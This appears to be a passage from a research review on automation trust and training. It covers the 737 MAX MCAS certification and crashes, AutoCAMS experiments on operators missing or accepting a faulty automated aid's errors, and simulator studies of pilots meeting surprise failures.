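In March 2016 Boeing proposed that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual and the list of differences from the Next Generation. A federal rule excludes information from flight manuals if it does not bear directly on airworthiness or if it concerns things outside the crew's control. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background without pilot input, that pilots would not encounter it in normal flying, and that existing procedures already covered a malfunction. The FAA accepted the proposal, although according to KNKT the meeting minutes do not formally record the reasons. The discussions did not consider the possibility of a faulty sensor triggering MCAS repeatedly.

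Boeing also made MCAS more powerful, raising its limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more at low speeds. Boeing told the FAA's test pilots about the change but did not update the main safety assessment of the stabiliser, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known.

AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that a committee of the US House of Representatives linked the decision to avoid simulator sessions with Boeing's eagerness to win orders. An aircraft that needed no extra simulator training was cheaper for airlines to operate and therefore easier to sell.

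Boeing relied on the existing procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", meaning one that keeps moving without a command. Next Generation pilots had memorised it, but the MAX course did not revisit it. A faulty MCAS also did not look much like the failure they had learned, because it stopped when the pilot trimmed, paused for five seconds and started again. An older function, the Speed Trim System, also moved the stabiliser automatically in normal flight, so some unexplained movement would have seemed ordinary.

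Nearly all pilots could have experienced this failure only in a simulator. Boeing counted 25 activations of the stick shaker during or shortly after takeoff, mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. At that rate of about one per 9.6 million hours, a pilot who flies 20,000 hours in a career has roughly a 1 in 480 chance of experiencing one. But Boeing had told the FAA that pilots did not need to know about MCAS.

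### The Lion Air crew that landed

On 28 October 2018, the day before the first crash, another crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta. Mechanics had just replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor with a repaired one that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain discussed the replacement with an engineer before departure.

The stick shaker started at liftoff and continued for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. The captain compared the instruments, decided the left ones were wrong and gave control to the first officer. As the captain reached for a checklist, an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer trimmed the nose up, but each time the trimming stopped, the column became heavy again. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds and twelve MCAS activations, the captain moved the cutout switches. A few minutes later the captain switched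 the electric trim back on, saw the nose-down movement return almost immediately, and turned it off for the rest of the flight.

This crew stopped MCAS without knowing anything about it, but they had some advantages, including a third pilot in the cockpit and a recent conversation about the faulty part. The captain also tested the diagnosis by turning the system on again, which was as close as any MAX pilot had come to practicing with this failure.

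The captain still did not understand what had happened. In a report to the airline, the captain wrote that the Speed Trim System had run in the wrong direction, probably because of a speed difference. The captain's entry in the maintenance log mentioned the airspeed and altitude alerts and a pressure warning, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. KNKT attributes these omissions to the captain's incomplete understanding of how the symptoms were connected. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines, tested the system and released the aircraft. The captain had been able to stop the failure and land safely without knowing its cause, but the next crew was left with the same faulty sensor and no warning.

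### Lion Air 610

The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of the previous day's problems before flight 610's morning takeoff. The same warnings appeared. The captain asked for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed, which pilots are supposed to know by heart. The first officer did not perform them and only began reading the checklist more than three and a half minutes later.

MCAS first acted when the crew retracted the flaps. The captain then had the flaps extended again, which disabled MCAS. About two minutes later the crew retracted them, with no recorded discussion, and MCAS started again. If the pilots had known that MCAS worked only with the flaps up, they might have left them down. Investigators later tried leaving the flaps down in a simulator and had no significant difficulty.

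Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than twenty times. The captain kept trimming the nose back up and held the aircraft near 5,000 feet, then handed control to the first officer without mentioning the trimming. In the last minute, the first officer responded to MCAS movements of up to eight seconds with trim inputs of one to four seconds. The force needed on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75-pound regulatory limit, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

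KNKT concluded that the absence of MCAS from manuals and training made the problem harder to diagnose. It also found weaknesses in more ordinary skills. According to training records, the first officer had already had difficulty handling the aircraft and identifying the right checklist, and the airline's extra briefings or rehearsals had not fixed this. The captain's records showed a need for better teamwork. Neither pilot knew about MCAS, yet the captain controlled the aircraft for several minutes and the first officer could not. KNKT thought the captain had learned the need for sustained trimming from training or experience. General flying skill therefore gave the aircraft some protection that a lesson on MCAS would not have provided.

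### Ethiopian Airlines 302 and the limits of a bulletin

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered a change to the MAX flight manual. The new text described the possible effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, including the growing nose-down force from repeated trim movements, and instructed pilots to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, move the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators around the world, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's written instructions but did not require formal training.

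*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the flight of Ethiopian Airlines 302 four months later. Shortly after takeoff, the plane's left sensor read 59 degrees higher than its right. When the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain trimmed back only part of that movement. MCAS acted again, and the captain fully reversed the second movement but not the remainder of the first. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and, based on the flight data, probably used them.

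The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut off the electric trim after two MCAS activations, whereas the Lion Air crew that landed had needed twelve. This suggests that the written description helped them recognise the failure, although they may have remembered the runaway stabiliser procedure from earlier training. But the stabiliser was still tilted nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact they made two very brief electric trim inputs, so the switches were probably no longer at cutout. Five seconds later MCAS acted for the last time.

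The pilots apparently knew which switches to use, but then turned the trim motor back on, although the bulletin had told them to leave it off. Unlike reading, a simulator session could have shown them how heavy the column would feel, how much trim to restore before cutting off the motor, and how tempted they would be to switch it back on. Still, we cannot tell from one flight whether practice would have saved them. Their sensor error was much larger than Lion Air's, and nobody put practised pilots through the same flight for comparison. Laboratory experiments with process-control operators have compared a warning with direct experience much more cleanly.

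Investigators disagree about whether the crew could have recovered. The NTSB held that they could have, with "appropriate crew management of the event" and existing procedures, according to comments quoted by Aviation Week. The Ethiopian investigators concluded that recovery was not achievable without an applicable procedure or appropriate training, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023) adds that the NTSB accused the Ethiopian investigators of paying too little attention to crew training and emergency procedures. Both agencies had a national interest, since an American company built the aircraft and an Ethiopian airline flew it. The NTSB is probably right that a crew that carried out the procedure well could have recovered, but pilots who had only read it may not have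 been able to do so amid a stick shaker and several conflicting alerts.

### The three-second assumption

In its safety analysis, Boeing relied on pilots to contain an MCAS failure. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that they would respond within three seconds, recognise the unwanted movement easily, trim away the extra force and follow any procedure they had memorised. On this basis, Boeing classed the failure as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous".

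That classification affected how many sensors the design needed. KNKT explains that the rules allowed a major failure to have a probability of up to one in 100,000 and to depend on a single sensor. For a hazardous failure the limit was one in ten million, which generally means using two sensors. So Boeing justified the single sensor partly by the skill of pilots who did not know the function existed.

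When Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not have to deal with the stick shaker or the airspeed and altitude alerts. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated MCAS activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would trim back fully each time. Accounts differ on whether Boeing tested the stronger version of MCAS. KNKT writes that the simulator tests covered only the 0.6-degree limit, whereas the NTSB writes that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after Boeing revised the system.

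Flight recorder data from Lion Air 610 show that the three-second estimate of pilot response time was fair for pulling back on the column but much too short for using the trim switches. When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back in less than two seconds but did not trim until MCAS had run for ten seconds. At the second activation, the captain took eight seconds to trim. KNKT points out that the pilots were reacting to a heavy column rather than to MCAS, which they did not know about.

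In December 2018 investigators from Indonesia and the United States, with staff from Boeing and Lion Air, recreated the flights in Boeing's engineering simulator. Crews who countered MCAS with the trim switches and then followed the runaway stabiliser procedure solved the problem. When they copied the short trim inputs of the accident flight, they could not hold altitude by pulling on the column. After two full activations without correction, one participant called the column "too heavy". Participants also found the airspeed checklist hard to finish and the recreated air traffic control calls distracting. Because they knew what would fail and why, the exercise showed that an informed crew could manage the failure but did not test how well a surprised crew would do.

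According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the House committee found that Boeing had learned during development that pilots might not diagnose the malfunction quickly. Boeing did not change the design or the training in response.

### Whether to call it a training failure

Many investigators would rank the aircraft's design ahead of training as a cause. KNKT wrote that the design "should not have allowed this situation". The House committee, quoted in Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*, concluded that Boeing failed in design and development and that the FAA failed in oversight. Kahn and colleagues, who compared Patriot with Aegis, use the MAX as an example of how design can cause even highly trained users to fail. They note that Boeing's principles call for designs based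 on pilots' past training and experience, and that MCAS may have violated this principle.

The case for blaming the design is strong. If MCAS had compared two sensors and stayed off when they disagreed, neither aircraft would have dived, whatever the pilots knew. Better training would only have improved the crews' chances. Blaming the crashes on a lack of training can also sound like a criticism of the pilots, who could not have asked for lessons on a function missing from their manuals. When the NTSB published its recommendations, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that they did not include an analysis of the pilots' actions.

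The design and the training were parts of the same decision. Boeing relied on the pilots as the safeguard against a sensor fault but did not give them the information and practice they needed. "Training failure" is a fair description of what Boeing and the FAA decided, but not of what the crews did. The first officer of Lion Air 610 is a partial exception, because the airline knew about his weaknesses and had not corrected them.

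The MAX case also fits the Air Force hypothesis only in part. The pilots lacked a mental model that included MCAS. They had no opinion of it, so they trusted it neither too much nor too little.

### Simulator training for the return to service

Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash. In September 2020, Good Morning America reported, aviation authorities and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met in London to review Boeing's proposed training. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again that November and reversed the earlier decision on simulators, requiring every pilot to complete a simulator session before flying the MAX. In the session, pilots saw MCAS work as intended near a stall, handled a runaway stabiliser using the hand wheel, and dealt with a false angle-of-attack reading during takeoff.

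This training gives pilots practice with failures, which the Ethiopian crew never had. Pilots learn how the sensor is linked to the false airspeed warnings, a link that the captain of the flight that landed had not worked out. They also feel how much effort it takes to trim by hand.

The accident record cannot show how well the training works, because Boeing changed MCAS at the same time. The new version compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and it always leaves pilots enough control to raise the nose with the column. Even a pilot who had skipped the simulator session would therefore be very unlikely to face what the two crews faced. A better test would give trained pilots the sensor fault without warning, months after the course, as researchers have done with other emergencies to study how pilots respond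 to surprise.

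## Process-control operators who met automation failures in training

The Ethiopian Airlines crew had read about false MCAS activation but had never practised handling it, and nobody knows what practice would have changed. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have studied a similar difference between being warned of a failure and experiencing one. They warned all participants that an automated aid could fail, let only some of them see it fail, and then recorded who caught its later failures. The participants were engineering students supervising a simulated spacecraft, so the experiments are better evidence about the effects of warnings and experience than about real control rooms.

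### The simulated spacecraft and its fault-finder

AutoCAMS is a computer simulation of the life-support system in a space capsule. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, carbon dioxide, temperature and other conditions within target ranges. Occasionally a valve leaks or jams, or a sensor gives false readings. The operator has to notice the fault, find its cause, control the affected subsystem by hand and order the right repair, which takes 60 seconds.

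When AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent), an automated aid for the operator, detects a fault, it raises an alarm, displays a diagnosis and recommends what to do. If it misses a fault, no alarm sounds, and an operator who takes this to mean that there is no fault makes an omission error. It can also misdiagnose a fault it has detected, and an operator who sends the repair order for the wrong diagnosis makes a commission error.

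The operator can check AFIRA against the raw data, such as tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings. Each reading appears only when the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds. The program logs every click, so researchers know what the operator looked at and when. They also know which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis, so they can work out what share of those readings the operator examined. The investigators of the Patriot and 737 MAX accidents had no such direct measure of checking.

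Checking takes attention away from other work. The operator also has to record a reading once a minute and click an icon as fast as possible when it appears at unpredictable times.

In the simulation, researchers can give two groups the same instructions, hours of practice and faults, and vary only whether AFIRA fails during practice. This lets them separate the effect of experiencing a failure from the effect of being warned about one. They can also stage rare failures that trainees might otherwise need hundreds of runs to encounter.

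### A warning compared with two missed faults

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 engineering students who had never used AutoCAMS for *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), and excluded one for not following the procedure. The students first learned to find and repair faults without the diagnostic aid, AFIRA, in a four-hour session. On another day they practised with AFIRA for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The researchers told all of them that AFIRA might fail and that they should cross-check it.

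For the warning-only group, AFIRA then handled all ten faults correctly. For the failure group, it missed two and diagnosed the other eight correctly. The students wrote down every fault they noticed, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how well they had done, so the failure group knew about both misses.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA dealt correctly with the first nine, missed the tenth, dealt correctly with the next two, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

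In the quiet periods before the first nine faults, the failure group opened about 19 readings a minute and the warning-only group about 14. When AFIRA missed a fault for the first time, 80% of the warning-only group failed to notice before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of the failure group. The warning-only students had been told to cross-check the aid and had spent hours learning how, yet most of them were not watching closely enough to catch the missed fault in time.

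The difference had gone by the second missed fault, when 22% of the warning-only group and 18% of the failure group made an omission error. By then the warning-only students had also experienced a missed fault. Their improvement is further evidence that experiencing a failure changes behaviour, this time within the same people. It also means that operators can learn this on the job, but in a real plant the first missed fault might cause the accident that training was supposed to prevent.

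These percentages describe few people, eight of ten students in the warning-only group and two of 11 in the failure group. The comparison leaves out two of the 23 students, and Bahner and colleagues do not explain why. If two of the eight in the warning-only group had caught the fault, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the paper's own test. The difference in readings opened was barely significant. Still, the effect on omission errors was large, and Bahner and colleagues had predicted it.

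The failure group could learn roughly how often AFIRA missed faults but not when to expect a miss, because nothing in the AutoCAMS training tied the misses to a condition that students could recognise, such as the fog in the ship example. The experiment therefore tested calibration but not resolution. Nobody asked the students why AFIRA missed faults, so the result supports the Air Force's claim about how practice affects behaviour more than its claim that practice teaches people how a system works.

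### Learning confined to one kind of failure

When AFIRA misdiagnosed the fourteenth fault, 74% of the students sent the wrong repair order it recommended, with little difference between the two groups. The failure group had not checked AFIRA's earlier diagnoses any more thoroughly, either. Over the first nine faults, students in both groups looked at an average of 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis before acting on it.

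Thorough checking helped students catch the wrong diagnosis. Those who caught it had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But experiencing missed alarms in training had not made the students check diagnoses more thoroughly.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey ran a companion experiment in which AFIRA's failures during training were false diagnoses instead of missed faults. Afterwards, as Bahner and colleagues summarise it, students who had met false diagnoses checked new ones more thoroughly than students who had only been warned. However, they did not look at more readings while AFIRA was reporting no fault. Taken together, the experiments give this pattern:

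| Failures met in training | Watching for faults while no alarm sounds | Checking the aid's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed faults | More than with a warning alone | No difference |
| False diagnoses | No difference | More than with a warning alone |

Bahner and colleagues regard this as partly good news. People evidently can distrust one function of a device and still trust another, which is appropriate when the functions differ in reliability. An operator who has learned to doubt the alarm can still use good diagnoses. In 1996, Muir and Moray had found instead that distrust spread from one function of a system to others.

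A course that stages one kind of automation failure may leave trainees no better prepared for other kinds, so Bahner and colleagues recommend including failures of every automated function. Patriot crews kept making mistakes in unscripted tests, which is consistent with this limit on training, although nobody there compared trained crews with untrained ones.

The "no difference" cells warrant caution. With about a dozen students in each group, a modest carry-over from one function to the other could easily have gone undetected, and the finding about false diagnoses in the companion experiment came from an exploratory analysis. By the time of the misdiagnosis, the warning-only group had also met two missed faults during the test, so the groups no longer differed much in experience. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* similarly criticizes earlier research on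 decision aids for comparing wrong advice with missing advice without separating the kind of error from how much people expected it.

Every student had just worked through two faults that the aid missed, yet about three-quarters still made the commission error of accepting its wrong diagnosis. This suggests that doubt about one of an aid's functions does not easily spread to another.

The pattern also seems to last for at least a week after training. In a later experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process with automation that either was fully reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. A week later, they were tested on both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the system misdiagnosed a fault. Misdiagnoses also led to far more operator errors than missed faults did. If an instructor has time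 to stage only one kind of failure, misdiagnosis is therefore probably the better choice.

### How long one early failure went on working

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked how quickly people return to their old habits once an aid starts working again. They divided 88 engineering students into four equal groups and used a version of AFIRA that carried out the whole repair as soon as the operator confirmed its diagnosis. AFIRA's first diagnosis in the working session was wrong for two groups and right for the other two. It then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row before a final wrong one.

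All the students knew how to find faults by hand. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey admitted only those who had passed a 45-minute test of this skill, according to *Misuse of automation* (2010), their earlier report of the same experiment. They also told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and instructed them to check every diagnosis.

The early failure sharply reduced students' ratings of how much they trusted AFIRA, and five correct diagnoses did not restore the ratings. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about twenty correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. Even then, ratings stayed below those of students who had seen no failure.

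Students who had met an early failure checked more thoroughly than those who had not, and the difference lasted for the whole two hours as trust recovered. They looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the other students. A researcher who relied on the questionnaire alone would have concluded that the effect of the early failure was fading, although the checking that protects against errors had not changed.

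Nine of the 44 students who had experienced no earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had experienced one (4.5%). The early and later failures were of the same kind, so the result agrees with the earlier experiments. It is also the clearest evidence in this group of studies that exposure to failures reduces commission errors as well as increasing checking.

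The difference between the groups was larger after five correct diagnoses than after twenty. After five, six of the 22 students without an early failure followed the wrong advice, and none of the 22 with one did. After twenty, three students without an early failure and two with one followed it. A fading benefit from the early failure could explain only part of this narrowing, because the students who had never seen a failure did better after the longer run. The numbers changed by only two or three people, so the experiment cannot settle whether the benefit lasts through a long period of good performance.

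### Students who looked at the evidence and missed it

A gap of five percentage points in checking seems too small to account for such a large difference in errors. Some students opened all the right readings but did not notice what was in them, which may help explain the difference.

In the 2008 experiment, about one in five of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at everything needed to refute it. The proportion was larger in another experiment that Manzey and colleagues reported in 2012. In that experiment, 42 students used one of three versions of AFIRA and 14 worked without an aid. After 18 correct diagnoses, AFIRA gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading needed to refute it.

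All 56 students had passed a test on identifying and managing faults, and 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed this fault correctly, so ignorance of the spacecraft cannot explain the errors. Students who caught AFIRA's mistake spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, apparently because they noticed that something did not fit. Those who missed it spent the same few seconds as usual.

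In the 88-student experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, and six of them had not checked everything. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, but could not give a clear reason. Among the 77 who had rejected the diagnosis, just four could not recall the readings they had checked.

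Operators can look at information without taking it in, much as a driver can check a mirror out of habit and still pull out in front of a car. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* reports a plainer loss of attention in eye-tracking of people reading mammograms, who looked less often and more briefly at cancers that the AI had missed.

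This fits poorly with the idea that poor understanding causes the errors. These students understood the system, knew that the aid could be wrong, and knew which readings to check, so more lessons on these points would probably have helped them little. Exposure to failures may instead give people a reason to take the check seriously. A student who has already caught a false diagnosis by AFIRA opens the nitrogen reading expecting that it might contradict the diagnosis. The low error rate after an early failure is consistent with this, although the experiment did not test it directly.

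Students also skipped more checks when checking took more effort. In the 56-student experiment, they made 97.6% of the necessary checks when a fault required only two readings, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible causes apart. Those whose version of AFIRA carried out repairs for them were the most likely to skip the interventions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar result from a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI.

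The students who relied on AFIRA had good reason to. Leaving out the one fault that AFIRA got wrong, they diagnosed nearly all faults correctly, compared with 91% for students working alone. Even with that fault included, they were right about 98% of the time. Their reliance did harm only on the rare occasion when the aid failed, but plants keep human operators to handle such failures.

### First failures after long reliable use

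Operators of the most reliable systems have the least experience of failure. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) notes that people who work with systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error and trust the system too much.

Manzey and colleagues expected to see the beginnings of this in the laboratory. They reasoned that each correct diagnosis would raise trust and that higher trust would reduce checking. They expected this habit to reinforce itself, because checking less would save effort and have no bad consequences as long as the aid kept working. Among students who had seen no failure, trust did rise over the first three half-hour blocks, but checking did not decline significantly. Those who had seen twenty correct diagnoses were also no more likely to follow the aid's wrong diagnosis than those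 who had seen five.

Long reliable use could still be harmful. Twenty correct diagnoses over two hours are a poor substitute for years of them, as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge. The students also knew they were in an experiment and had been told that the aid was imperfect, so they may have been expecting it to fail. Real operators on a quiet night shift have much less reason to expect a failure.

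If using reliable automation makes people complacent, more practice with it could make them more so. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training with automation in a flight simulation, at low, moderate or high reliability, and then had them look for malfunctions while doing two other tasks. They report that high, constant reliability increased complacency, which they defined as the inability to detect a malfunction. In their summary, they mention no benefit from the longer training.

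The AutoCAMS experiments support the same conclusion. In the 2008 experiment, four in five of the students who were only warned that the automation could fail missed the first silent fault, despite about five hours of practice. Experiencing two automation failures within an hour of practice prepared students to catch such a fault, which the rest of the training had not done.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

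Parasuraman and Manzey appear to contradict these findings in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Yet Manzey had co-written the two 2008 experiments in which training with failures helped, and in 2012 he and his colleagues again recommended that instructors consider such training.

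The experiments support the review on instructions. The researchers told every student to check the aid, yet between a fifth and four-fifths of those who received only this warning missed or accepted its first failure. This shows that a warning is not enough. The experiments cannot show whether a warning helps at all, because none included a group that received no warning, and such a group might have done even worse.

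No training in these experiments eliminated the errors. Among students who had practiced with faults that the automation missed, 18% still overlooked the first such fault in the test, and a few students who had met a false diagnosis in practice accepted another. The evidence therefore agrees with the review if its word "prevented" means "eliminated", since no known training does that for automation bias. But if the review means that training makes no difference, the 2008 results on omission errors and the 2012 results on commission errors contradict it.

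Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation in the review makes the narrower reading more plausible. They argue that complacency and automation bias both depend on attention and arise from the combination of the person, the situation and the system. Training changes only the person, so it cannot remove other tasks that compete for attention or make a laborious check quick. The AutoCAMS results also fit their separate conclusion that "simple practice" does not overcome complacency.

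More recent reviews have not settled the matter, but they allow that training may help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It also cites research showing that people's early interactions with a system strongly shape their later behaviour. This is consistent with the effect of a single wrong diagnosis at the start of the 88-student experiment, and is a reason to stage a failure in the first hours of training, before habits form.

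The AutoCAMS results give encouraging but limited support to the hypothesis that poor training causes misplaced trust. Adding practice with failures, while changing little else, reduced errors, which shows that a lack of such practice can cause them. Neither accident record could show this. But some participants in the same experiments made the error even though they had all the relevant knowledge and the evidence was on their screens.

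### Small samples and the cost of too much doubt

The participants in all the AutoCAMS experiments described above were students. Manzey and colleagues argue that engineering students are fairly similar to the people who operate such systems, which is reasonable as far as technical ability goes. However, the students had no career at stake and no years of habit to overcome. The share who followed a wrong diagnosis also varied widely. It was 74% in one experiment, 43% in another and about 20% in two more, although all used versions of the same simulation. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of the training effect than for its size.

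In the 2008 experiment, the test followed the training on the same day, and in the 88-student experiment, the early failure happened during the working session. The 45-person experiment was a stricter test because it came a week after training, and the differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during its three hours. But an operator may wait years for a failure. *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000) used a spacecraft life-support simulation to study longer periods, but remembering how to do a task is different from continuing to doubt a machine that keeps being right.

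Operators can also doubt automation too much. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists distrust caused by a machine's past errors among the reasons people rely on it too little. In the 88-student experiment, students who had met an early failure checked more of the evidence without taking measurably longer to decide, which is somewhat reassuring. But Manzey and colleagues do not report how often these students rejected a correct diagnosis, the error that too little reliance would produce.

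The danger grows if the aid fails far more often in training than in service. In the 2008 experiment, the two rates were similar. AFIRA failed on two of ten faults in the failure group's training and on three of 14 in the test, so the extra checking the group had learned suited the test well. But if an aid in a real plant missed only one fault in a thousand, a trainee who judged it by the training sessions would expect it to miss 200. If that trainee checked at the same rate as the AutoCAMS students, they would open about 2,200 more readings in an eight-hour shift than a colleague who had only been warned.

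Most of that extra checking would be wasted unless a missed fault would have very serious consequences. Instructors could tell trainees how often the aid really fails, so that seeing failures in training teaches them what a failure looks like without misleading them about the rate. The AutoCAMS experiments did not test whether trainees would believe that figure just after seeing the aid fail twice in an hour.

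## Simulator training for airline pilots and ship navigators

The students in the AutoCAMS experiments had worked with their automation for only a few hours. Airline pilots train in simulators throughout their careers and practise many emergencies they will never meet in flight. But instructors usually run these drills in a set form and often tell the pilots what will fail and when. Real failures come without warning, so researchers have tested whether skills from predictable sessions carry over to unannounced failures.

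### The same emergencies in an unfamiliar form

In 2013, the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams studied 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented in the form they knew from training. They often struggled when the same emergencies were then presented in circumstances that differed from the usual drill, and some made critical errors.

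Casner, Geven and Williams studied pilots' responses to a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on takeoff, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*. Their measures included response times, lost altitude, errors and successful recoveries. When an event surprised the pilots, they responded more slowly and followed the procedures less accurately.

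A lack of flying skill cannot explain this, because the same pilots had just shown that they knew the right responses. They may have failed to recognise the emergency in its new form, or recognised it but performed worse under stress. Researchers distinguish surprise, caused by rare, unfamiliar or puzzling events, from startle, caused by sudden, loud or threatening ones. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* shows how they produce each in a simulator. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that either can make pilots discard well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. The 2013 study could not separate the two.

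Casner advised airlines, "Don't just practice emergencies in one way". That is a reasonable inference, but the study did not test it, since no group of pilots had trained differently. The emergencies also involved the aircraft and the weather, not the automation. An earlier study, by Beringer and Harris in 1999, found that pilots also reacted slowly to automation malfunctions, and sometimes in ways that made matters worse.

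### What an announced drill leaves out

Handling an automation failure takes several steps, and an announced drill covers only the later ones. Van Leeuwen's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training* (2020), describes these steps for autopilot failures. The pilot notices that the autopilot is behaving abnormally, identifies the faulty sensor or system, and works out which autopilot functions depend on it. The pilot then switches to another source of information or, if there is none, to a simpler level of automation.

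An instructor who says "the airspeed sensor is about to fail, so switch to this mode" has done the first three steps for the pilot. The pilot can become very good at pressing the right buttons without ever having to decide whether the autopilot is still working properly. The drill teaches what to do when the system is outside the trust envelope, but not how to tell that it has left. The ship operator from the earlier example would have the same problem after practising only when an instructor had announced that the fog was too thick for the aid.

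Annemarie Landman, a Dutch researcher who studies how pilots respond to surprise, told PsyPost (2018) that skills learned only in scripted scenarios can be "brittle". They work in the situation the pilot expects but may fail in an emergency, when the pilot first has to make sense of what is happening. In a study of surprise stalls, one pilot described starting with a different "mental image" of the upcoming task and having to change it quickly. Landman said it was still unclear how best to train pilots for this.

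### Varied practice with engine and rudder failures

Landman's group at Delft and the research institute TNO then compared two ways of practising. Twenty airline pilots, who had flown more than 8,000 hours on average, flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, a type most of them hardly knew. Each pilot did 14 short practice runs with an engine or rudder failure, about half an hour in all.

Ten pilots had predictable practice. The instructor told them what would fail and how to respond, and they flew the same kind of failure repeatedly before moving on to the next. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the failures and varied the timing, the wind and the side on which an engine failed. These pilots knew that something would go wrong but not what. They tried to handle each failure before hearing the explanation, then flew another version of it.

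This variation changes irrelevant details from run to run but keeps the underlying principle the same, so that trainees learn which features matter. Here the principle concerned uneven thrust. When one engine loses power, the aircraft turns and rolls towards it, and the pilot counters this with the rudder and the ailerons (control surfaces on the wings). Both need fast-moving air to work. Below about 80 knots they can no longer overcome the pull of the working engine at high power, and adding power makes the problem worse.

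In the main test, the right engine gradually lost more than half its thrust during takeoff from an unfamiliar airport, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both failures but not together, and nobody had taught them how to land in this condition. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight in that group, four lost control in the air and four came down off the runway. As their speed fell to 80 knots, pilots with varied practice used an average of 19% of full throttle on the good engine, compared with 56% for the others.

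That is a large effect for half an hour of practice, and the professional pilots had not rehearsed the problem they faced. Three pilots in the varied group had already experienced the central problem when they briefly lost control during practice, but the difference remained significant without them.

Better recognition does not seem to fully explain the varied group's advantage. Its pilots took 22 seconds on average to name the engine failure, against 20.5 seconds for the predictable group. They were quicker to name the rudder failure, but too few pilots named it at all for the difference to be significant. Their advantage was mostly in what they did afterwards, which suggests a better mental model of how thrust, speed and control affect one another. They also rated the events as easier to understand, at 3.95 on a five-point scale against 3.10, although a pilot who has just landed safely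 may feel that the problem made sense.

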